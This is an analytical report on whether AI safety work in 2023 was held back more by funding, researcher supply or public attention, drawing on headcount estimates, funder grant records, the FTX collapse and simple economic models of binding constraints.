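# Was AI safety limited by money, people or public attention in 2023?

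## The money, people and public attention available to AI safety in 2023

AI safety is research, policy work and supporting activity aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In 2023 it was a small field with a handful of large donors, and the people in it disagreed about what was slowing it down. Some thought that it lacked money, and that good projects and capable researchers were going without grants. Others thought that it lacked people, and that donors had more to give than the available researchers, managers and grantmakers could use well. Still others thought that it lacked public and political standing, and that too few voters, officials and established scientists took the danger seriously or trusted those who warned of it.

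A software engineer who thought AI safety was limited by money had a reason to keep a well-paid job and donate. One who thought it was limited by people had a reason to leave that job and retrain as a researcher, and one who thought it was limited by public attention had a reason to go into politics or campaigning.

### The work and the people doing it

Most of the field did technical research. Some researchers tried to work out what neural networks compute internally (interpretability), others looked for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, and others tested models for dangerous abilities. The idea behind this testing, called model evaluation, is that developers often do not know what a new model can do when they release it, so someone should check for dangerous abilities early enough for the company to tighten its security. *Shallow review of live agendas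 in alignment and safety*, a survey of 2023 research, estimated that 13 full-time staff worked on model evaluation at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and about 50 elsewhere.

Besides technical researchers, the field included policy researchers, who studied how governments and companies might control the technology, and a few advocacy groups. Training programmes brought in newcomers. The best known, MATS, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

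The best headcount with a clear date comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. In January 2023, Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that around 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. His estimate of about 800 more people in complementary roles was very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 2,357.

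Hilton's figure is in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. He left out people in training, engineers whose systems safety researchers might use, and wider work on AI ethics. The figure is the geometric mean of three estimates, which put the number of technical researchers alone at 196, 267 and 580. The highest estimate came from a method that counted a share of academic computer science as AI safety. Any claim that people were scarce therefore depends a good deal on how much of academia one counts.

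Stephen McAleese had reached a similar total a few months earlier in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which listed 277 technical researchers organisation by organisation. About 80 of them worked in companies, chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 70 were in universities, with the largest group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Fewer than 50 worked for non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The remaining 80 were independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes, a group that depended heavily on small personal grants.

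These numbers were tiny compared with the AI industry. In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared 300 researchers working on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) with perhaps 100,000 working to make AI more capable. The 100,000 figure is doubtful. McAleese had seen it the year before and thought it far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. He still had little doubt that such people outnumbered the safety researchers.

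The field was also very young. McAleese's later count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), includes about 1,100 people, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones, and roughly a third of the technical groups it lists date from 2022 or 2023. Advocacy was even newer, and of the nine advocacy organizations listed, only the Future of Life Institute and the Future Society were doing such work before 2022. One reader pointed out that each revision had also raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that the latest count was probably too low by half or more.

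### Effective altruism and the funders

Much of the field's money and staff came through effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources. Its followers compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how little others are doing about it, and how far extra effort would help. AI risk did unusually well on the first two tests because the possible harm was enormous and almost nobody was paying to prevent it. The movement had donors who chose causes this way, and an organisation, 80,000 Hours, that steered graduates towards those causes.

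McAleese cites a figure of about 450 people working on AI safety in 2021, out of some 2,000 highly engaged members of the movement. He found fewer people in the whole field a year later, so the two counts must have been based on different definitions, but the overlap between the movement and the field was still large.

Four funders mattered most, and the typical size of their grants shows whom each one served.

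- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest; it gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and its median AI safety grant was about $257,000.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), second in size, drew mainly on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and had a median grant of $100,000.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected money from many donors and made small grants, with a median of $25,000, often to individuals.
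- The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money from the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, lasted nine months.

These medians come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which compiles the funders' own grant databases. The four funders were not fully independent of each other. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022, and the SFF also gave to the LTFF. After FTX collapsed, most of the philanthropic money came from two fortunes. Companies paid for their own safety teams out of revenue and investment, and governments had barely begun to spend.

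Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator within the effective altruism (EA) movement, and had supported work on AI risk since 2015. Its chief executive, Berger, recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that other grantmakers almost entirely neglected the subject in 2015. He also wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's programmes had little or no connection to EA, and that he wanted somewhat more independence from a brand the organisation could not control.

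### What people believed before 2023

Around 2012, the effective altruism movement had plenty of interested people but hardly any money, with starting salaries of about £15,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*.

80,000 Hours had reversed its view by 2015 and now thought talent was scarcer than money. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defined a cause as short of a certain kind of talent if one more paid worker of that kind would bring much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary, and gave AI safety as an example. Two research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants but might not find good enough people to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it judged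 that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. The article said other wealthy donors were waiting for researchers to appear. It also argued that higher salaries would not help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people wanted to learn them.

The article gave reasonable evidence for 2015, though that evidence rested on one grant round and on what donors said privately. It also mentions funders who held back because they doubted that the research could succeed at all, which is a different obstacle from a lack of staff. 80,000 Hours withdrew part of the message in 2018, when its *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* conceded that the phrase had caused confusion and that problems usually lack particular skills rather than talented people in general.

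Todd, who had helped to start 80,000 Hours, estimated in its July 2021 article *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion. The movement had about 7,400 active members, 2,600 of them "committed". The money had grown by some 37% a year since 2015, faster than the membership, and donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, around 1% of it. Todd called the excess of money relative to people a "funding overhang".

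He illustrated the idea with numbers that he described as semi-made-up. He assumed that EA donors employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. The surplus is what remains of that 2% after paying the salaries. The first two rows below are his. The other two repeat his calculation after the losses of 2022. The third row leaves out the FTX money, and the fourth also halves Moskovitz and Tuna's share, because Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half that year before partly recovering.

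| Case | Committed money | Members | Cost of employing 30% | Income at 2% | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10bn | 2,500 | $75m | $200m | $125m |
| 2021 | $50bn | 7,500 | $225m | $1,000m | $775m |
| 2021 estimate without FTX | $29.6bn | 7,500 | $225m | $592m | $367m |
| Also halving Moskovitz and Tuna's share | $18.4bn | 7,500 | $225m | $367m | $142m |

On Todd's assumptions, the losses of 2022 reduced the surplus to about its 2015 level but did not eliminate it. This result depends heavily on the assumed cost per employee. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation twice their salary. At $200,000 per employee, the surplus in the last row becomes a deficit of $83 million.

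A larger difficulty in applying any of this to AI safety is that the $46 billion was for every cause the movement cared about, including global health, and donors meant to give it over decades. EA spending on AI safety in 2019 was about $40 million, less than a thousandth of that sum, according to an earlier 80,000 Hours estimate repeated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. A researcher could be turned down for lack of money while the movement as a whole was rich. Todd also warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80% in a crash.

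He thought the scarce people were researchers who could think up large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could judge them, a narrower group than the slogan about talent suggests. He would typically have chosen one such person who fitted the role well over a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. He guessed that junior candidates outnumbered jobs, with about 240 supporting jobs coming up each year and perhaps 1,000 early-career members looking for one.

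Expectations peaked the following spring. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022), a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and noted that Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it. He estimated that spending only the return on the movement's wealth would mean about $2 billion a year. The Future Fund aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. MacAskill expected such sums to be hard to spend, especially in fields like AI risk, which had few or no organisations able to absorb them. He therefore urged people to design projects that could grow with funding, even if that made them somewhat less efficient. Grants were still hard to get, as the Future Fund had just rejected over 95% of the applications to its open call.

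In July 2022, after technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen but before FTX failed, Todd wrote *Let's stop saying funding overhang*. He preferred to talk about the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a donor will still fund a project. He guessed that the bar for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, had been 10 units in 2015, fallen to 2 at the height of the boom and then risen to 3. By his estimate, money was harder to get than six months earlier but still much easier to get than in 2015.

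These calculations did not count public standing separately. Todd mentioned political capital, reputation and public support in a single sentence, as resources one could treat as a special type of labour. That was harder to do in 2023, when AI risk became a common subject in the mainstream news. Berger admitted that the level of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy. That interest also led reporters to ask whether one funder had too much influence over the debate.

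### Main events, November 2022 to early 2024

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the dates of the FTX bankruptcy and of the funding announcements by the British government and the companies.

- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy, which ends the Future Fund.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Early 2023: Open Philanthropy lifts a pause on new commitments to its work on catastrophic risks.
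- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 24 April 2023: The British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- August 2023: The LTFF appeals to donors to cover a shortfall.
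- 25 October 2023: The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announces a $10 million safety fund.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 14 December 2023: OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for outside safety research.
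- 27 March 2024: Open Philanthropy says that it aims to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it can find good enough projects.

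## What it means for one input to be the binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would speed up progress now, while more of the other inputs would add little or nothing. Open Philanthropy's March 2024 plan to double its spending on catastrophic risks, for example, depended on finding good enough projects. Another $100 million would have put people to work within months if good projects were waiting for a donor, but it would have changed little that year if such projects were scarce.

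Economists who study poor countries use "binding constraint" in much the same way. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) is written for governments that cannot carry out every reform at once. It measures each obstacle by how much welfare would rise if the government eased it slightly, which is zero if the obstacle does not bind. It recommends starting with the obstacle that scores highest, and warns that this need not be the largest one. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from dropping the tax if its firms have little wish to invest. Similarly, a long list of unfunded AI safety projects is weak evidence that money was the binding constraint, because the projects may also lack anyone able to run them.

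### Two formulas

The simplest model assumes that each post needs one salary and one qualified researcher, and that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other:

Researchers at work = min(B ÷ c, Q)

Here B is the yearly budget, c is the yearly cost of one researcher, and Q is the number of people above the talent bar, the level of skill needed to contribute. The function "min" takes the smaller of B ÷ c and Q. Money is the binding constraint if B ÷ c is smaller, while people are if Q is smaller, in which case part of the budget goes unspent.

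Real research is less rigid. An organisation with few researchers can buy them more computing time and hire assistants, so that each gets more done. Economists often describe inputs that can partly replace each other like this:

Research output = A × K^a × L^b

L is the number of researchers, K is the money spent on everything else, and A stands for how efficiently the field turns both into results. The exponent a is roughly the percentage by which output grows when K grows by 1%, and b is the same for L. Every input now adds something, so the useful comparison is the gain per dollar:

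Gain per dollar = extra output from one more unit of an input ÷ cost of that unit

The input with the highest gain per dollar is the nearest thing to a binding constraint. In a version written for economists, 80,000 Hours put its 2015 definition of a talent shortage in similar terms, comparing how strongly output responds to the talent with how strongly it responds to the funding needed to hire that talent at market rates.

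### An invented example

Suppose the field has $10 million a year and each researcher costs $200,000, so it can fund 50 researchers. If the hiring standard is high and only 30 people meet it, people are the binding constraint and $4 million goes unspent. If the standard is lower and 80 people meet it, money is the binding constraint and 30 qualified people have no post. Which input is binding can therefore depend on the hiring standard, even when the budget and everyone's skills stay the same.

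Now suppose that the 50 people who pass only the lower bar need supervision, and that 10 of the 30 stronger researchers will each supervise three trainees. The field can then use 60 people, which is still more than it can pay for. An extra $2 million would pay for all 60. An extra $4 million would pay for 70, but only 60 could work, so $2 million would go unspent while 20 qualified people looked for posts. The field would then be short of mentors, though the unspent money could be mistaken for a lack of talent and the rejected applicants for a lack of money.

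A training grant can change which input is binding over time. In the high-bar case, a funder could spend $1 million of the idle money on training 20 people, and the mentors would have room for them. A year later, 50 people would pass the high bar, which is as many as the budget pays for. The $1 million would therefore add 20 researchers over two years, even though extra money looked useless over one.

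| Case | Money pays for | Field can use | At work | Added by $1M more | Added by one more person who needs no mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bar, $10M | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower bar, $10M, no mentors needed | 50 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Lower bar, $10M, 10 mentors | 50 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Lower bar, $14M, 10 mentors | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1, or 4 if that person also mentors |
| High bar, $10M, a year after the training grant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

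When the field is short of both money and people, it can grow only if it gets more of both together. 80,000 Hours likewise wrote in 2018 that an organisation can be short of money, a certain skill, both or neither. An organisation short of neither may still lack managers or a clear idea of what to do next.

The mentor limit simplifies a real difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) explains why organisations with fewer than 30 staff hire slowly even when they value good staff highly. They can train and come to trust only a few newcomers at a time, and one bad hire can temporarily undo the work of several good ones. Adding people can therefore reduce output where managers are scarce. Hausmann and colleagues describe the same kind of interaction in trade policy, where cutting one tariff can make a country worse off if a more harmful one remains.

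Under the second formula, the 30 researchers in the high-bar case could spend the idle $4 million on computing and support staff. Suppose one more qualified researcher is available at $200,000. If b is 0.9 and a is 0.1, hiring that researcher raises output by about 3%, while spending the same sum on computing raises it by about 0.5%. If both exponents are 0.5, the increases are about 1.7% and 2.5%, respectively. People who agree on every budget and headcount can therefore still disagree about what is scarce if they disagree about how far computing can replace researchers.

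The price of the next researcher also matters. *Constraints on effective altruism* cites Vipul Naik's 2014 suggestion that organisations short of talent might simply be paying too little. But an employer who raises pay to attract one newcomer may, in fairness, have to raise it for everyone. 80,000 Hours calculated that if an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, the new hire costs it about double the old salary. If the whole $200,000 in the invented example is pay, a 10% rise for 30 researchers costs $600,000, and the newcomer's own pay of $220,000 brings the total to $820,000. Someone who says that people are scarce may mean that the next good researcher costs several times as much as the last.

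### How attention and legitimacy enter

Research prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, for example a company that changes how it trains a model or a government that writes a rule. A simple way to represent this is to multiply:

Findings in use = findings produced × share noticed × share of those accepted

Attention determines how many findings officials and companies notice, and legitimacy determines how many of those they accept as credible. Suppose the 50 researchers produce 100 findings a year, and officials and companies notice 20% of them and accept half of those, so that ten are used. Doubling the share noticed would add ten more. Getting the same increase through research would take another 50 qualified researchers and $10 million a year. More research would not increase the number used if officials and companies accepted none of the findings.

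Attention and legitimacy can also move in opposite directions. If a scandal raised the share of findings noticed to 60% but cut the share accepted to 15%, only nine findings would be used.

Todd's idea of treating political capital as a special type of labour leads to a different conclusion. On that view, a politically skilled person adds roughly as much as any other scarce specialist. But if political capital multiplies the effect of research, its value depends on how much research there is to pass on. Raising the share of findings that get noticed from 10% to 20% brings one more finding into use when the field produces ten a year, and a hundred more when it produces a thousand. A person could therefore consistently hold that research was the priority in 2015 and that public standing had become the scarcer input by 2023.

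Treating the inputs as multiplied together overstates the case for public standing, because a safety team inside an AI company can put some of its findings into practice without persuading any voter or minister. Campaigns and policy work also need skilled staff and money to pay them, so a campaigner who says that public standing is the constraint may well be asking for money too.

### McAleese's argument

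In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, revised January 2025), Stephen McAleese discusses whether AI safety is limited more by money or by talent. He thinks the question has no definite answer because it depends on how talent is defined. The higher the bar for talent, the more the field is short of people rather than money.

He says the usual argument for a talent shortage is that donors can provide money quickly, while researchers take years to train. He responds that the effective altruism movement contained many talented people, and that more money could have paid for more training. A lack of money might therefore have limited the number of training places, and so the number of researchers. Conversely, donors often give only when they see promising research, so an apparent shortage of money may come from a shortage of people able to produce it.

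80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 that earlier demonstrations of progress in AI safety had brought large increases in funding. In 2018 it traced the shortage of certain skills to the large funders who had arrived from 2014 onwards, whose money created jobs faster than people could learn to do them. A talent shortage of this kind can disappear overnight if a large donor fails, even if no one has gained the missing skills.

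A reader of McAleese's post added that if the bar for useful work is extremely high, the field needs to spend heavily on finding and developing exceptional people, and the programmes that do this may be short of money. This seems right, but it assumes that money can produce such people. In the invented example, the grant worked because mentors had room for 20 trainees and all 20 reached the bar.

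McAleese also suggests that leadership may be scarcer than money or talent. MATS, the mentoring programme, turned away most of its applicants in summer 2023 and cost less than $1 million, so he doubts that it lacked candidates or funds. He guesses that few people could mentor in such a programme or set one up. The rejections alone do not establish this, since the applicants may have fallen below the bar. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review published in May 2026, partly supports him. It describes plenty of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones to supervise them, but it found only anecdotal evidence about founders and leaders.

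He himself concludes that all three held the field back to some extent. That is plausible, and almost unavoidable when inputs can partly replace each other, but it gives a donor or job-seeker no ranking of the three.

### The swap test

McAleese also offers a thought experiment that does produce a ranking. Would the field be better off with one more talented person, or with that person's salary, say $100,000? If talented people are plentiful and money is short, the money is better, because the field can quickly hire someone else with it. If money is plentiful and talented people are few, the person is better, because the money would go unspent.

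A fair comparison has to use the full cost of employing someone, which is more than their salary. If an employee costs twice their salary, as McAleese assumes elsewhere, $100,000 would hire half a person. The result also depends on whether the newcomer's pay is already covered. In the lower-bar case with $10 million, a newcomer without funding adds nothing, while $200,000 adds one researcher, so the money is worth more. If someone else pays the newcomer, both options add one researcher. The definition that 80,000 Hours used in 2015 assumed that the worker's pay was covered. In this simple model, that definition can reveal a shortage of people, but it can never show that the money is worth more than the extra person.

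The answer also depends on who is choosing. *Talent vs. funding constraints* describes two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, so it would choose a good hire over more money. The other has less than $1 million and would choose the money, because it cannot afford the suitable people who have approached it. For the field, it might be best to shift some money from the first to the second, which requires a grantmaker who knows and trusts both.

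An organisation may also overstate what a new employee adds to the field. *Altruistic Organizations Should Consider Counterfactuals* argues that if that person would otherwise have done useful work elsewhere, the field gains only the difference. Organisations that raise funds easily also place little value on another donation. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives this as one reason why leaders in its 2018 survey valued keeping a recent hire at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. Such high valuations may mean only that the organisation has enough money.

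Skill level changes the result even more. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions. The best researchers produce far more than others for similar pay, so people in almost any field will choose an especially good researcher over extra funding. That choice is little evidence of how much they would value the next ordinary applicant.

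Management time widens the relative gap between stronger and weaker candidates. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net contributions are therefore $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The employer gains nothing by hiring the third candidate, even though they can do the job. An organisation can therefore value its existing staff highly and still reject competent people.

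Timing matters too. The 2018 survey asked leaders what they would want in return for losing a recent hire for three years. By then the organisation had already paid to find and select the person, and knew they were good. It has done none of this for the next hire, who might take more than a year to find and train. Someone deciding whether to retrain faces an even longer wait. 80,000 Hours suggested that people investing in their skills think 5 to 20 years ahead, while organisations usually describe their needs for the next year or so.

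To address these problems, 80,000 Hours drafted a better question. Respondents imagine a genie that offers either to create a new job applicant or to give a sum of money to whatever they think would do the most good. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by the same margin as the last hire appeared to be. Respondents then name the sum that would make the two offers equally attractive. This version doesn't take a worker away from another project, and it lets the money go where it is most useful. The answers still rely on intuition, and most leaders had thought about the earlier question for only a couple of minutes.

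### What the evidence would have to show

Growth economists also use other tests. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) lists four signs that a lack of skills is limiting a country's growth. Employers pay a high premium for skills, growth picks up when the supply of skills increases, firms work around the shortage, and industries that need few skilled workers do better than those that need many. All four depend on how scarce skills are relative to other inputs. More schooling does not always raise incomes. Schooling expanded greatly in Ghana after 1970 but incomes stagnated, while Thailand made less progress in schooling and grew much richer.

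They also read wages together with unemployment. High pay and low unemployment among graduates suggest a shortage, while low pay and high unemployment suggest a surplus. If pay and unemployment are both high, the graduates may have the wrong skills or be unable to reach the employers who need them. AI safety in 2023 could have resembled this last case, with organisations valuing their staff highly while many applicants could not find jobs. But pay is a less reliable guide here than in an ordinary labour market, because many people accept low salaries for work they believe in.

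The same reasoning can be applied to each kind of evidence about AI safety.

| Evidence | Money binds if | People bind if | Attention or legitimacy binds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant records | Researchers stop work when a donor leaves | Willing donors leave money unspent for lack of good projects | Research grows but few companies or governments use it |
| Grantmakers' accounts | They reject projects that they would approve with a larger budget | They have money but see too few strong proposals | Good projects fail because decision-makers will not listen |
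| Applications and hiring | Qualified people cannot find paid work, though someone could supervise them | Well-paid posts stay empty after a serious search | Able people stay away because they doubt the field's credibility |
| Expert surveys | Leaders prefer the full cost of the next hire to the hire | Leaders prefer the hire, even if the money could go anywhere | Leaders would give up both for access to decision-makers |
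| Polls and press | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | People have not heard of the risk, or distrust those who warn of it |
| Policy decisions | Officials want advice that nobody can afford to prepare | Officials want experts and cannot find them | Officials receive sound proposals and ignore them |

A shortage of grantmakers can look like two of these patterns. If a fund has too few staff to judge its applications, good projects go unfunded, as they would if money were scarce, and the fund's balance grows, as it would if good projects were scarce. Interpreting rejection counts and unspent money therefore requires knowing how the grantmakers used their time.

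The collapse of FTX comes closest to a natural experiment, because it removed a large donor within days. If money was the binding constraint, researchers should have lost their jobs and good projects should have closed. If people were the constraint, other funders should have been able to support the best projects with money they had not been spending. But the collapse also damaged the reputation of the movement that Bankman-Fried had financed, so slower progress in the field afterwards could reflect that damage as well as the lost money.

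## What the grant records show about money

Large funders publish lists of their grants, so anyone can add up what they gave to AI safety. For *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese used a script to total each year's AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funders. He counted work on severe risks from advanced AI and left out research on problems such as bias, privacy and disinformation. Open Philanthropy also gives to the LTFF, so he subtracted those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting the same money twice.

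McAleese's figures for 2023 are about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. The LTFF figure is partly guesswork, since the fund granted $6.67 million for all purposes and McAleese judged that about two thirds went to AI safety. The SFF figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme whose main funder was Jaan Tallinn. The 2022 column below comes from the first version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, written in 2023.

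| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | $46M |
| SFF | $7M | $30M |
| LTFF | $5M | $4.3M |
| FTX Future Fund | $32M | none |
| Total | $117M | $80.3M |

The total fell by nearly a third, mostly because the Future Fund ended. The three remaining funders gave almost as much as before ($80 million, down from $85 million), because the SFF's increase nearly made up for Open Philanthropy's cut.

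The size of that cut is uncertain because the databases record when a funder awards a grant, not when the recipient spends it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI over five years. The databases count all of it towards 2021, though the centre would have had only about $2.2 million a year to spend. If Open Philanthropy had awarded the Center for AI Safety its $5.16 million grant in January 2023 instead of November 2022, the apparent cut would have been about $17 million rather than $27 million.

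Funding in 2023 was low only compared with the boom before it. According to earlier estimates that McAleese collected, the field spent a total of about $9 million in 2017 and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

The money also came from very few people. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the 2023 total and the SFF 37%, and each relied mainly on one fortune. New grantmakers did little to change this. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five that had opened since the start of 2023, four of which were committing a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million. Some of that was for other causes, some came from Tallinn, and it was unclear how much was new.

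### Companies and universities

AI companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so McAleese worked out what it would cost to employ their safety teams at a non-profit:

Contribution = people on the safety team × median salary × 2

The factor of two is his rule of thumb for the full cost of an employee, based on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

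| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per employee | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6M–15M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9M–20M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2M–32M |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2M–5.5M |

His model gives a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Under his own rule, Anthropic's cost per employee should be $720,000, but correcting it adds only about $3 million. The multiplier matters more, since with mid-range team sizes, MIRI's ratio gives about $27 million and Redwood's gives $55 million. The teams may also have been larger than he assumed, because his middle values add up to 60 people, while his 2022 count had about 80 working in companies. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies spend far more on computing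 than non-profits do.

A researcher whom the LTFF had turned down could get this money only by taking a job at one of the companies. The spending is therefore some evidence of how much safety work took place, but little evidence of whether independent researchers and non-profits were short of funds.

McAleese estimated $11 million for universities in 2023. About $10 million of this was a new programme at the US National Science Foundation. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so the estimate counts some of Open Philanthropy's money twice. The other $1 million is his guess at what universities spent on AI safety from their own or government money. His bounds for it ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related research is included, such as work on making AI systems robust. He chose a low figure because he believed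 effective altruist funders already paid for most of the academic groups working on AI safety.

Adding companies, universities and about $2 million from small donors to the three funders gives roughly $125 million for 2023.

### Revisions and disputed totals

McAleese revised the post in January 2025. The first version had data from only one SFF funding round for 2023, worth $13 million, and the full-year figure was more than twice that. The median SFF grant fell from $216,000 to $100,000 in the revision, which suggests that many of the additional grants were small.

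The revised post still gives two totals for the Future Fund's AI safety grants, about $20 million from February to June 2022 and about $32 million from February to August. Both could be right only if the fund gave $12 million in the last month or two of that period. Using the smaller figure would reduce the 2022 total in the table above to $105 million.

Readers disagreed about what to count. One forecast $189 million for 2024, after another reader corrected a $20 million addition error. The forecast included $30 million for company teams, $30 million for the Future of Life Institute and $20 million for one year of the British government's taskforce budget. McAleese later counted $111.2 million in actual grants for 2024, leaving out company teams and the taskforce and including only $5 million for the Institute. Two people who say AI safety received $190 million and $110 million a year may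 therefore not disagree about any particular grant.

### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, half a year after it opened, according to Fortune (2022). Most of it went to causes other than AI, including $10 million to one startup for vaccine research. If McAleese's figure of $32 million is right, AI safety got about a fifth. The AI grants he lists include $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory, and $490,000 to a summer programme for students.

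An award was a promise to pay, often in instalments. When FTX failed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Fortune reported that another of Sam Bankman-Fried's charities put on hold the payments that ProPublica, a news organisation, was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024. McAleese's total counts awards, so he warns that it may be too high if much of the money never arrived.

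Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can demand the return of some payments it made shortly before it failed, to share among its creditors. According to McAleese, recipients had to give back many of the donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before the filing. A small research group could lose next year's budget and also owe money it had already spent on salaries. Berger wrote that grantees had made decisions based on promises that "never materialized or were clawed back".

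Someone whose grant fell through in November had few places to apply that winter, even though the three remaining funders' total giving for 2023 looks nearly steady. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments until early 2023, and the SFF usually held just two funding rounds a year. Open Philanthropy did open a programme for people who had lost Future Fund grants, which helped some of them. Berger wrote that the applications led Open Philanthropy to strong projects, which is some evidence that the Future Fund had been paying for good work that needed a new donor.

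The larger loss was money that people had been counting on for later years. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and that its collapse more than halved his organisation's estimate of future philanthropic funding for work on catastrophic risks. Where it lacked clear data, Open Philanthropy assumed that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the amount spent:

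Benefit = k × ln(S), so benefit of one more dollar = k ÷ S

Here S is the field's total funding and k is a constant. Halving S doubles the benefit of the next dollar, so Berger concluded that further grants had become more than twice as cost-effective. If S is instead what funders actually gave, which fell from $117 million to $80 million, the next dollar becomes only about 1.5 times as useful.

Whichever figure one uses, this is a reason to think money had become scarcer, but it doesn't measure how scarce money was. The formula assumes that funders pay for the best projects first and that there is always another, slightly worse project to fund. The second assumption would be false if the field were limited by a lack of people rather than money.

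### Open Philanthropy's assets and funding bar

Much of the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets in 2022 came from a drop in the value of Moskovitz's shares in Meta, which owns Facebook. By Berger's figures, the assets had recovered about half of the loss by March 2024 but were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

Open Philanthropy's grants to all causes nevertheless rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. By his next review, they had passed $750 million a year. By McAleese's count, AI safety's share of these grants fell from about 11% in 2022 to about 6% in 2023. The field's largest donor therefore had enough money to give AI safety several times as much, but chose to spend most of its budget on other causes, chiefly global health.

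Part of the explanation is that Open Philanthropy became more selective after FTX failed. It raised its funding bar for catastrophic risks, partly to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX years. He gave no figure for that increase, but the bar in global health, where his team can compare projects more exactly, roughly doubled.

One grant that no longer met the standard had helped buy Wytham Abbey, a conference and workshop venue in Oxford. Open Philanthropy had approved the grant when FTX's promises made money look plentiful, and later asked the owner to sell the building.

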